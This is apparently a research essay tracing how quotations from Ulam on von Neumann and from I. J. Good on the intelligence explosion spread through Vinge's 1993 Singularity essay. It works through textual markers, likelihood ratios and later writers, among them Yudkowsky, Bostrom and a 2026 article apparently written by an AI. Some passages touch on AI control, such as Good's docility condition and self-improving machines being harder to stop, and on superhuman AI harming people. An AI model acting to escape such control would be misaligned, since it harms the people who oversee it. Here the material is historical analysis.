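1. Record the writer's exact wording and citation, including the punctuation, the page numbers, and the points where each quotation starts and stops. Use the earliest edition available, because later editors may have corrected it. Record the sentence that introduces the quotation too.
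2. Collate the wording with page 5 of Ulam's article and with pages 33 and 78 of Good's paper, and list every difference.
3. Collate it with each version of Vinge's essay. If the writer shares a peculiarity with only one version, the words probably came from that version, though perhaps through somebody else.
4. Look for the markers, in the reference as well as in the quotation.
5. Look for anything the writer could have got only from the originals. For Ulam, this might be the page number or von Neumann's worry about the future of abstract science, which comes just before the sentence. For Good, it might be the forecast that the explosion will transform society in an "unimaginable" way. Such a detail is evidence that the writer, or the writer's source, had seen the original, but the writer may still have found the passage through Vinge. A detail that is in neither Vinge nor the originals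 suggests another source.
6. State a conclusion and how confident it is. Copying is almost certain if the writer credits Vinge, and very likely if there is a strong marker and no sign of the original. An accurate quotation with a correct reference usually leaves the question open.

### How the versions differ

The printed proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), show which text is earlier. Vinge's paper is on pages 11–22, with both quotations on page 13, and lists 30 sources. It matches his web text at every point that matters here, including the doubled "any", so the web text preserves the symposium paper.

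The text with 32 sources, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, is a revision of the symposium paper, which its notice calls "the original version". It nearly corrects the misquoted commandment from *Dune* and shares several changes with the shorter text on Hans Moravec's site. The shorter text has the same title and numbered sections as a copy of Vinge's essay whose introduction, signed by Stewart Brand, refers readers to a book review "on p. 95". Brand must have been writing for a magazine issue, so the shorter text is the *Whole Earth Review* version. Vinge probably revised the symposium paper first, and he or the magazine's editors then shortened the revision.

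| Point of difference | NASA print and web text | Text with 32 sources | Magazine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source numbers for Ulam and Good | 27 and 10 | 28 and 11 | 1 and 2 |
| Ulam's sentence | "ever accelerating" | "ever accelerating" | "ever-accelerating" |
| Comment on von Neumann | "still thinking of normal progress" | "thinking of normal progress" | "thinking of normal progress" |
| Good's definition | "any any man" | "any any man" | "any man" |
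| Definition of the Singularity | "our models must be discarded" | "our old models" | "our old models" |
| Commandment from *Dune* | "in the form of the mind of man" | "in the likeness of the human mind" | not quoted |
| Title given for Ulam's article | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | the same | the same |
| Part number of the *Bulletin* issue | "part 2" | "part 2" | omitted |

The most useful differences between versions are often outside the quotations. A writer who repeats Vinge's remark that von Neumann was "still thinking" of normal progress probably used the symposium paper or the web text, because Vinge or an editor removed "still" from the later versions. The annotated version in the 2013 anthology follows the magazine's wording at least in places, so a quotation that matches the magazine may have come from the anthology instead.

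The machine-readable text of NASA's scan has no ellipsis between the two passages from Good. The scanning software may have missed the dots, since it also turned "domain" into "do'in" a few lines later. Anyone who wants to treat a missing ellipsis as a sign that a writer copied from the NASA print should first check an image of page 13.

A reference to *Whole Earth Review* is weak evidence that a writer had the magazine, because the words may come from another version of the essay. The bibliographic entry for Vinge gives the magazine's volume and pages, but its abstract has "depend in large part on improvements" where the magazine has "depend on improvements".

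It is easier to tell whether a writer consulted the NASA volume. Its foreword places the symposium at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, while the online catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), places it at the Lewis Research Center. A writer who mentions the hotel, or cites page 13 for the quotations, has probably seen the proceedings or relied on another writer who had.

### The markers

| Marker | Rating | Main reason for caution |
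|---|---|---|
| Ulam's article cited as "Tribute to John von Neumann" | Strong | The word may be on the cover of the issue |
| Good's two distant passages joined, and stopped at "need make" | Strong | An earlier book may have made the same selection |
| Introduction saying that "Stan Ulam" "paraphrased" von Neumann | Moderate | Both choices of words are natural |
| Ulam's full page range, 1–49, with no page for the sentence | Fairly weak | Many reference styles ask only for the full range |
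| The doubled "any any man" | Weak as a general test | Most copiers would correct it |
| The hyphen in "ever-accelerating" | Weak | Many copy editors would add it |
| Ulam under the 1950s, then Good under the 1960s | Very weak | The dates of the texts dictate the order |

The wrong title, "Tribute to John von Neumann", is a useful marker because Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958) gives a reader little reason to invent it, and even the running heads repeat the correct title. But the article appeared in a memorial issue, and the publisher could have used another title on the cover. Anyone relying on this marker should first check the cover and contents page of volume 64, number 3, part 2. If the wrong title appears there, a later writer could have copied it from the issue without reading Vinge, and the marker would be much weaker. Even if it doesn't, someone who had read the article might remember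 it as a tribute and make the same mistake independently.

The sign of copying in the Good quotation is a combination of three choices: starting at the definition, jumping to the forecast in the conclusions, and stopping at "need make". The stop alone is weak evidence, since writers often end a quotation at a comma and print a full stop, but all three choices are much less likely to occur together by chance. This test doesn't work for the many writers who quote only the definition and the passage on the intelligence explosion.

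The doubled "any" in a later quotation is quite a good sign of copying, but few writers or editors would leave it in. It could also arise independently. In the NASA print, one "any" ends a line and the other begins the next, and a typist can easily repeat a word at a line break.

### What the wrong title is worth

A marker is worth most when it is common among copiers and rare among independent readers. Suppose that half of the writers who take the reference from Vinge, directly or indirectly, repeat his wrong title. Suppose also that one in fifty of those who work independently from Ulam's article give the same wrong title. Nobody has counted, so both figures are assumptions. The likelihood ratio is

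0.50 / 0.02 = 25.

To update a judgement, multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds after seeing the title = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If copying and independent reading seemed equally likely beforehand, the wrong title raises the odds of copying from even to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. Among 100 copiers and 100 independent readers, 50 copiers and 2 independent readers would give the wrong title, a ratio of 25 to 1.

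The other 50 copiers and 98 independent readers give the correct title. About a third of this group are copiers, so a correct title is only weak evidence that a writer worked independently. Copiers can correct a reference without rereading the passage.

The starting odds matter too. A biographer of von Neumann would probably read Ulam's article anyway, so a researcher might start with odds of 1 to 10 that the biographer copied from Vinge. The wrong title would raise those odds only to 2.5 to 1. If the cover turned out to have the word "Tribute", and one independent reader in five used it, the ratio would fall from 25 to 2.5, and even starting odds would become 2.5 to 1, or about 71 per cent.

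Multiplying in a further ratio for "part 2" or for the page range would be a mistake, because both appear next to the title in Vinge's source list, and somebody who copied one probably copied them all. The Good marker comes from a different part of the essay, but it is evidence about a different quotation, and a writer may have copied Good from Vinge but read Ulam in the original.

The calculation also doesn't distinguish copying directly from Vinge from copying through another writer. Suppose 100 writers took the reference from Vinge, 100 took it from another writer who had copied it from him, and 100 worked independently. If half of each group of copiers keep the wrong title, 50 writers in each of those groups give it, along with 2 of the independent writers. A writer who gives the wrong title is therefore unlikely to have worked independently, but is equally likely to have copied directly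 or through someone else.

The procedure can be tested on a writer who reveals his source. The bookseller J. F. Ptak writes in a blog post that he was looking for an early use of "singularity" and reached Ulam's article through Vinge's paper. He cites the article as "Tribute to John von Neumann", number 3, part 2, pages 1–49, and introduces the quotation by saying that "the great Stan Ulam" paraphrased von Neumann. The part number and his unhyphenated "ever accelerating" both fit every version of Vinge's paper except the magazine's. These markers would have identified Vinge as his source without his admission. One case doesn't show how many copiers keep the mistaken title, but it is a clear example of the mistake spreading as expected.

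### False positives

A publisher's house style can create or remove a match between two texts. Publishers add hyphens, change quotation marks, shorten page ranges and correct obvious typos. Two books may both have "ever-accelerating" only because their copy editors added the hyphen, and a writer who copied the web text word for word may end up matching the magazine text.

Shared intermediaries are harder to detect. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* introduces Vinge's opening prediction as an "oft-quoted statement" and then says that Vinge "refines his estimate of the time scales involved". Both phrases are in an older copy of Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity. History of Information puts the second in quotation marks, so its author was evidently quoting someone, most likely Wikipedia's editors. Anyone who compared the page only with Vinge's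 essay would find his words there and could wrongly conclude that the author had copied them directly.

The page has its own peculiarities, which could help identify anyone who copied from it. It dates Vinge's *Omni* column to January 1993 instead of January 1983, and it changes his "Shortly after" to "Shortly thereafter". It calls the symposium paper "What is the Singularity?", the title of the copy on the site of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has written several books predicting the Singularity. The title suggests that the author either used Kurzweil's copy as well or mistook the essay's first heading for its title.

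When writers copy one another, a marker of copying from Vinge looks better supported than it is. If ten articles give the same wrong title and nine of them took it from the tenth, together they are evidence of only one writer's use of Vinge. Publication dates help to rule out copying from an article that had not yet appeared, but they don't show that a later writer copied from an earlier one, because both may have used Vinge directly. The best evidence that writers copied one another is a mistake they share that Vinge did not make.

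### Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity

Many people have edited Wikipedia's article, so different parts of it can have different sources. Two copies from different dates give different answers.

The older Wikipedia copy comes from a web archive address dated September 2014, but the latest events it mentions are from 2012. It quotes Ulam's sentence twice without a reference, starting both times at "ever accelerating". The editors credited von Neumann with coining the term and wrote that he "spoke of" accelerating progress in the mid-1950s.

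Neither Ulam nor Vinge gives that date, and Vinge's quotation starts five words earlier. The editors may have had another source. One possibility is Kurzweil's foreword to *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's unfinished book, which the article mentions as citing von Neumann's use of the term. That foreword is worth checking for the date and the shortened quotation. The article cites and discusses Vinge's essay, but nothing in this version's treatment of Ulam strongly suggests copying from it.

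The later Wikipedia copy, which has references dated as late as 2018, adds a citation for Ulam's "Tribute to John von Neumann", volume 64, number 3, part 2, page 5. The title and part number match Vinge's web text, but Vinge gives no page for the sentence, so whoever supplied "page 5" had seen the article or relied on someone who had.

The citation is also marked as a link to a PDF. If the link leads to Ulam's article, anyone who opened it would have seen the correct title at the top. The simplest explanation is that an editor already had Vinge's reference, directly or through another writer, and used the article only to find the page. Alternatively, a later editor may have added the page number without looking at the title. Either way, the reference very probably goes back to Vinge. The main reason for doubt is still that the cover of the issue has not been checked.

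A later writer may have taken the quotation from Wikipedia rather than Vinge. The later copy of the Wikipedia article gives the sentence in full once, from "One conversation" to "could not continue", with no hyphen in "ever accelerating". That wording matches Ulam and most versions of Vinge's essay equally well. But in the article's introduction, an editor dropped "ever", leaving "centered on the accelerating progress of technology". A writer who also omits "ever" but otherwise quotes the sentence in full has quite likely copied Wikipedia's introduction.

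Neither copy of the Good quotation shows signs of coming from Vinge. The older copy ends at "need ever make", before the condition about docility, which the later copy restores. Neither includes the forecast from Good's conclusions. The older copy's editors also wrote that machines would need to surpass human intellect only "slightly", whereas Good's definition requires them to "far surpass" it, so the editors were probably paraphrasing someone other than Good or Vinge.

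The older copy also gives the wrong pages for Vinge's essay in the NASA volume. It lists them as 115–126, but according to the volume's table of contents, those pages belong to a paper by J. Storrs Hall. The later copy has the correct pages, 11–22. A writer who cites Vinge's essay with the wrong pages almost certainly copied the reference without opening the volume, perhaps from Wikipedia before an editor corrected it.

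Comparing two copies doesn't reveal who made these changes or when, but Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles and records the date of each edit. Searching the article's history for "Tribute" should find the edit that added the title, and the editor may have named a source in the edit's comment.

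## Writers who repeated the pairing, 1996 to 2026

Some of Vinge's most influential early readers adopted his idea of the Singularity without repeating the pairing of von Neumann and Good. The clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk. In *Sites*, a mailing-list message of 18 November 1996, he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". He said it would make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans must be, and explain "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity".

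In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky wrote that he had found the idea on page 47 of a library copy of *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), a collection of Vinge's stories. He read there that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He published his own essay a few months later. Vinge had already used the phrase in *Omni* in 1983, so the idea reached Yudkowsky in wording older than the 1993 essay.

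The sentence on page 47 is about the limit to prediction, the part of Vinge's idea that Ulam and Good support least. Yudkowsky made this limit the theme of his first essay. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he calls the event "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

By September 1998 Yudkowsky also thought that superhuman beings, even ethical ones, might take people apart for their atoms because it was efficient. Good had asked for a docile machine 33 years earlier, but Yudkowsky mentions only Vinge in his account of how his views changed. He may have read Good by then. Still, writers who put Ulam and Good at the head of a tradition are arranging texts by date, and Yudkowsky's account is a good reason not to treat that order as a record of who influenced whom.

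The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick first published *The Spike*, his book on the Singularity, in 1997, according to the SF Encyclopedia. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) quotes Vinge's remark that the event may still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown" when it comes, but he stops before the pairing. The next sentence in Vinge's essay introduces Ulam, and Good follows a few lines later. Broderick turns instead to Daniel Clemmensen, who thought it illogical to predict the date of the Singularity even ten years ahead.

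Broderick also relies on Clemmensen to describe the runaway, in which people and the Internet would form a hybrid mind, perhaps around 2006, that would start rewriting itself and correcting its own defects. This is close to Good's explosion, but Good does not appear in the excerpts. He is also absent from Broderick's account of a talk that Vinge gave to computer specialists in San Diego in February 1995. According to Broderick, Vinge discussed hardware trends and Penrose's objection, then asked what a thinking machine would build five months later. People could evidently learn the whole argument, from Vinge or from others, without hearing of a forerunner.

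Broderick's quotation shows roughly which copy of the essay he had. He quotes Vinge as writing "As we move closer to this point", where Vinge's web text has "closer and closer". The magazine text has a rewritten version of the sentence, so it can't be the source. Broderick most likely used the revised text with 32 sources, unless he trimmed the phrase himself.

### Complete copies of the essay

Vinge's caveat that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress has survived best in complete copies of the essay. The notice on the web text allows anyone to copy the "entire article", and the notice on Vinge's magazine text allows noncommercial copying if the whole article is included. Anyone who reprinted the essay under those terms therefore had to include the caveat.

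Several reprints of Vinge's essay include both the von Neumann and Good passages, with the caveat between them. Two examples are *What is the Singularity?*, on Ray Kurzweil's site, and the copy of Vinge's web text on The Decoder, a news site about AI. Their source numbers show that they come from different versions of the essay. The annotated version also has the caveat, but its wording is that very few "foresaw" the event, where the others have "saw".

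Kurzweil's site published the excerpts from *The Spike* in July 2001, and a journalist or blogger could easily have found the pairing there. But a writer who quotes only Ulam's sentence doesn't have to include the caveat that follows it in Vinge's essay. The caveat also depends on Vinge's definition of the Singularity, so it makes little sense in an article that hasn't yet introduced him.

### Good's passage in early writing on AI risk

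Yudkowsky later put Good first when writing with colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their abstract opens with Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. It cites Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book only for the later name, "the Singularity", and does not mention von Neumann. Yudkowsky and his colleagues then say that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

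That purpose probably explains the choice. An organisation that wants to prevent something has to describe how it would happen, and Good's paragraph does so in three sentences. Ulam's sentence gives no cause except progress itself, which few people would want to prevent.

The abstract also changes Good's claim slightly. In it, machines make themselves smarter, whereas in Good's widely quoted lines they design other machines. Good does mention self-improvement elsewhere in the paper, in his reply to the story about a machine that feared for its job, so the summary isn't false. But the change matters for control. If a machine designs a successor, people might be able to inspect it before switching it on. There is no such obvious stopping point when a machine improves itself while running.

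### A complaint on Vinge's behalf

Broderick (2012), an admirer of Vinge, complains that Vinge is "often denied due priority", usually by writers who cite the von Neumann conversation and Good's intelligence explosion. His example is the philosopher David Chalmers, who published a paper on the Singularity in 2010. Broderick says Chalmers also acknowledged John W. Campbell's science fiction from the 1930s.

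Broderick had followed the subject since at least 1997, and by writing "usually" he treated the pairing as a habit, so Chalmers was unlikely to have been the first to repeat it. The complaint is also ironic, because Vinge had put both passages in his own essay to show that others had seen the event coming. Anyone who used them against him may have been relying on his research. Broderick doesn't say how Chalmers came across the passages or whether he credited Vinge with finding them, so his description doesn't show whether Chalmers copied the pairing.

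Whether Vinge deserved priority depends on what he is credited with doing first. Broderick is right that the two passages do not by themselves undo Vinge's priority for his combination of ideas, since neither von Neumann nor Good develops the failure of prediction. Broderick then says he is pleased that the novelist Robert Heinlein had sketched the Spike some 60 years earlier, which suggests that he objected more to how writers used forerunners than to their naming them.

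Broderick refers to "a briefly described conversation between John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam (1958)". In academic style, the year identifies Ulam's article, but a reader who doesn't know the style, or who is reading quickly, could easily take it as the date of the conversation.

### A writer who did his own research

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, published a timeline of early ideas about AI risk the same year. It is the best example of a history that did not depend on Vinge's. Muehlhauser cites Vinge for the argument that people could not confine a superintelligence, but he doesn't use Ulam's sentence. For von Neumann he cites a 1948 paper and the 1949 Illinois lectures, which Vinge never mentions.

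His treatment of Good is even stronger evidence that he did not copy from Vinge's essay. He draws on five of Good's works, published between 1959 and 1982, while Vinge cites only the 1965 paper and a rule whose source he could not find. On the intelligence explosion, lukeprog quotes Good's 1959 version, which warns about extermination, and mentions the 1965 paper only for the later name and as further reading.

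In the comments, another forum member doubted that the history had been worth the time. lukeprog replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach such ideas independently. Those aims gave him good reason to look beyond the usual quotations, and unlike most people who quote Good, he had research assistants.

The timeline quotes Good's 1982 work but mistakenly leaves it out of the references. Although lukeprog did independent research, he may have first heard of Good from Vinge's essay. The material he found afterwards came from other sources.

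### Barrat, Bostrom and the passage on its own

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat also worked independently, but he interviewed people who had known Good. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, describes his trip to Virginia Tech to meet them. Good's friend Golde Holtzman told him that three things stirred Good's feelings: the Second World War, the Holocaust and Turing's fate. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, said that Good had later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, a change Vinge's essay does not mention.

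Barrat says that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out both the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge omits the opening sentence but keeps the condition.

Barrat and Vinge also draw opposite conclusions from Good's sixteen-word condition about docility. Vinge says that Good did not pursue the disturbing consequences, while Barrat thinks the condition shows that Good was "acutely aware" of the danger. The condition is too short to be strong evidence for either view. Barrat's conclusion is the better one, but the best evidence for it is in Good's other writings, especially the 1958 lecture and the 1970 paper.

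The 1958 lecture also contradicts Barrat's chronology. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, that the first talks behind the 1965 paper came two years later, and that the intelligence explosion "was born" then. But Good had described the explosion to an IBM audience in December 1958. Barrat may have relied on Good's memory, since he cites a 1996 interview in which Good traced the paper to his interest in neural networks. Barrat could still be right about the cause, though his date is about four years late.

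Like Vinge, Barrat omits the three bracketed references after "left far behind" without marking the gap. But he also quotes Good's remark that people will fear and respect ultraintelligent machines, and perhaps even love them, which Vinge does not include. Barrat evidently had more of the paper than Vinge's extract and still made the same cut, so the missing references are not a sign that a writer copied from Vinge.

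The next year the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted Good in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership. In the passage, available on the reading site Bookmate, Bostrom writes that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials of the scenario and calls the quotation "oft-quoted". His version ends with the condition about docility, while Vinge's then skips ahead to the forecast in Good's conclusions. Nothing in the wording suggests that he took it from Vinge, and by 2014 he could have found an accurate text in many places.

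Some of those quotations came from Barrat. A course page at Roanoke College quotes Good's remark about the last invention and cites *Our Final Invention* as its source. The quotation ends at "need ever make", leaving out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Barrat had printed this short version first, as an example of what other people quote, and complained about it. The page also includes Good's opening sentence about human survival and Barrat's comment that control "isn't a given". Where all three appear together, they probably come from Barrat.

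Some pages credit Good with the whole idea. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* does so in its title. This is the attribution Broderick feared, though the page relies on Good alone. Good can be credited with the idea of a runaway in machine design, but not with the idea that human forecasting would fail.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, quotes "Good's classic paper" in order to test its argument, so the quotation begins at the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The post then turns to computer chess, where processing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially over more than thirty years, but ratings rose in almost a straight line. If exponentially better inputs bring only steady gains, machines that design machines might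 not produce an intelligence explosion.

That is a reasonable challenge to the step Good defends least, but the straight line depends partly on how chess players measure skill. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 100 points this gives 0.64, the figure in the post. Leaving draws aside, the odds of winning are 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. They rise to about 3.2 to 1 with a lead of 200 points and 10 to 1 with a lead of 400. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The chess record shows that the answer depends on the measure, and Good never says how he would measure intelligence.

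Ulam's sentence reporting von Neumann's view makes no claim about rates of improvement that anyone could check against chess ratings.

### Three changes to Ulam's sentence

Writers who repeat Ulam's sentence tend to change it more than those who repeat Good's. Good gives a definition and an argument under his own name, so they are fairly easy to quote correctly. Ulam's sentence is harder to quote because it reports a conversation with von Neumann, who was more famous than Ulam, and its first words sound unimportant.

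The most common change is to attribute Ulam's words to von Neumann. The clearest recent example is Danaylov's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (2025). Danaylov writes that von Neumann "warned of" accelerating progress, "as described by his biographer and colleagues", then quotes the sentence starting at "The ever accelerating progress". He leaves out the opening words about a conversation and never names Ulam. He also presents the remark as a warning, though Ulam's report expresses no alarm.

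Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, an undated explainer on a German computing magazine's site, also misdates the conversation. It says that Ulam attributed the quotation to von Neumann "in a 1958 conversation". The two men cannot have talked that year, because von Neumann died on 8 February 1957. If the phrase means that Ulam was talking to somebody else, it is still wrong, because he published the sentence in an article. The writer probably gave the conversation the article's publication year, a mistake that is easy to make from a phrase like Broderick's.

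Computerwoche's quotation also leaves out "and changes in the mode of human life, which". The magazine marks the gap with dots, but the cut removes one of the conversation's two subjects. It also turns Ulam's side comment into the main statement, so that progress itself "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. The page misspells "progress" as "progess", which would make copies of the quotation easy to identify if anyone repeated the error.

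The explainer quotes the opening prediction from Vinge's abstract just before it turns to Ulam, so Vinge's essay is a possible source. But the writer can't have read the essay carefully. The explainer says Vinge doesn't specify whether the end of the human era would be good or bad. In the essay, Vinge asks how bad it could be, answers "pretty bad", and gives human extinction as one possibility. He does conclude that the new era may be too different to judge as good or evil, but only after considering the question. The writer may have seen only the abstract, or a quotation from it.

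The remaining change is to treat the sentence as being about AI. Rob Toews did this in *Forbes* by including it in a list of quotations about AI. Smith corrected Toews's attribution and date, but argued against the sentence as if it were about superintelligence. He says that human thinking depends on the whole body, including the gut, the hormones and the immune system, and that any error in simulating so complex a system makes the simulation diverge completely from the original. He concludes that superintelligence is a myth and "therefore, so is the singularity".

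Even if Smith is right about superintelligence, his argument doesn't refute what Ulam wrote, because technology could change human life beyond recognition without thinking machines. His argument is also stronger against copying a particular person into a computer than against building an intelligent machine. A simulated storm soon departs from the real one but still behaves like a storm, and a simulated mind might likewise drift from the person it was modelled on but still be able to think. Smith treated Ulam's sentence as a claim about AI and so dismissed it without discussing accelerating progress.

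A writer can make any one of the three mistakes without the others. Together they produce an almost entirely false sentence that seems much more impressive than the original: in 1958, the inventor of the modern computer warned in his own words about superintelligent machines. Each mistake makes the sentence more useful to someone who wants a famous forerunner.

### New words for von Neumann

Danaylov goes further and attributes to von Neumann a "working definition" of the Singularity as the moment beyond which technological progress will become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". He cites no source, and Ulam's article contains no such definition.

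The supposed definition resembles Vinge's 2005 slides, which summarize Ulam's idea as progress becoming "incomprehensibly complex and rapid". Three of the ideas match, in almost the same words but a different order. Danaylov or an earlier writer may have mistaken a paraphrase like Vinge's for von Neumann's own definition. But the words are natural enough that two people could have chosen them independently, so the resemblance doesn't establish this. Searching for the exact definition in texts published between 2005 and 2025 could help test the explanation.

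If Vinge's summary is the source, he changed the quotation more after 1993 than he did in the essay, and a careless writer would only have had to add quotation marks to the summary.

Danaylov also credits von Neumann with the insight that intelligence "externalized in machines" may evolve far beyond its creators. He relies on the sentence from the obituary, which cannot support that claim. The 1949 lectures on automata would give it some support, but he doesn't mention them.

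Danaylov doesn't mention Good in the article, and he mentions Vinge only as someone who came after von Neumann. He knew Vinge's work, since he had reproduced the *Omni* column on the same website in 2012. But he starts Ulam's sentence where older copies of Wikipedia start it, and like Wikipedia's editors he says that von Neumann "spoke of" the idea in the 1950s. He therefore probably took the quotation from an encyclopedia or a similar secondary source rather than from Vinge's essay.

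### The pairing in July 2026

*What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), an article on the writer Daniel Miessler's website, again pairs Ulam and Good. According to a note marked with a robot symbol, "Kai" did the historical research and wrote the prose after being given the thesis, structure, definitions and ending. Kai Magnus therefore appears to be an AI system.

The article quotes Ulam's sentence in full, beginning with "One conversation centered on", and correctly attributes it to Ulam. The citation under the quotation gives the source as "Tribute to John von Neumann", the wrong title that Vinge gave in 1993, but the endnotes give the correct title, volume and issue. The quotation and the bibliographic details seem to have been taken from different places.

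Other details also point to Vinge. Magnus quotes Vinge's prediction from the abstract, which the magazine text doesn't have. The article also quotes his statement that "our models must be discarded", without the word "old" that he or an editor added in later versions. Both quotations fit the symposium paper or the web text. The reference to Ulam therefore very probably comes from Vinge, unless the cover of the *Bulletin* has the same wrong title.

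A person who repeats a wrong title has usually seen it in a particular document. If an AI system did write the article, it might have opened Vinge's essay during its research, or it might have learned the title in training from any of the texts that repeat it. The wrong title would still be good evidence of where the mistake began, but much weaker evidence of what the writer had read.

Magnus paraphrases Good instead of quoting him, so the paraphrase can't show the best marker for Good, which is Vinge's joining of two distant passages. It also changes the argument by defining the ultraintelligent machine as one good enough at design to build "a better machine than itself". Good says only that it could design "even better machines", which may mean better than people could design. Magnus's definition assumes the stronger claim, which Good's argument needs but doesn't establish, and Magnus doesn't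 argue for it either. Magnus also omits Good's condition about docility.

Magnus omits Vinge's caveat but keeps part of its meaning, saying that von Neumann made his claim "decades before anyone could have meant AI by it". Like Vinge, Magnus separates von Neumann's idea from machine intelligence, but the history is wrong. Turing was already writing about machines overtaking people in 1951, so von Neumann could have meant AI. A better reason for separating the two ideas is that Ulam's sentence gives no sign that he did.

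Magnus's article says that von Neumann saw the horizon, Good explained why people would reach it fast, and Vinge explained what it was. Vinge was more careful about von Neumann. Magnus also says that Vinge's thirty-year window has "basically closed". That is true of the thirty years given in the essay's abstract, but in the body Vinge gave 2030 as his latest date.

### The works compared

In the table, "caveat" means Vinge's comment that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress. A dash means the work does not use Ulam's sentence, so the caveat does not apply. The last column gives the likelihood that the writer took the quotations, directly or indirectly, from Vinge's essay.

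| Work | Ulam or von Neumann | Good | Vinge's role | Caveat | Copied from Vinge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's messages, 1996 and 1998 | Absent | Absent | Credited with the Singularity | — | No quotations to copy |
| Broderick, *The Spike* excerpts, 2001 | Absent | Absent | Quoted up to the sentence before Ulam | — | No quotations to copy |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, abstract, after 2005 | Absent | Paraphrased | Cited for the later name | — | Open |
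| Chalmers, 2010, as Broderick describes him | Conversation cited | Cited | Denied priority, in Broderick's view | Not mentioned by Broderick | Open |
| lukeprog, 2012 | Von Neumann's own work, 1948 and 1949 | Five works | Cited on confinement | — | Very unlikely |
| Barrat, extract from his 2013 book | Absent | Quoted, with the opening sentence and docility | None in the discussion of Good | — | Very unlikely |
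| Bostrom, passage from his 2014 book | Absent | Quoted, with docility | None | — | Open, with no sign of it |
| Roanoke College, after Barrat's book | Absent | Quoted, without docility | None | — | No, Barrat is the stated source |
| History of Information, undated | Absent | Quoted as the origin of the concept | None in the claim | — | Open |
| Princeton CITP, undated | Absent | Quoted from the middle | None in the quotation | — | Open |
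| Computerwoche, undated | Shortened, "1958 conversation" | Absent | Abstract quoted | Lost | Possible |
| Toews in *Forbes*, as Smith reports him | Von Neumann's own words, dated 1958 | Not discussed by Smith | Not discussed by Smith | Lost | Open |
| Danaylov, 2025 | Von Neumann's own warning, Ulam unnamed | Absent | Named as a later figure | Lost | Unlikely |
| Magnus, 2026 | Quoted in full from Ulam, with Vinge's wrong title | Paraphrased, without docility | Quoted and discussed | Lost | Very likely for Ulam, open for Good |
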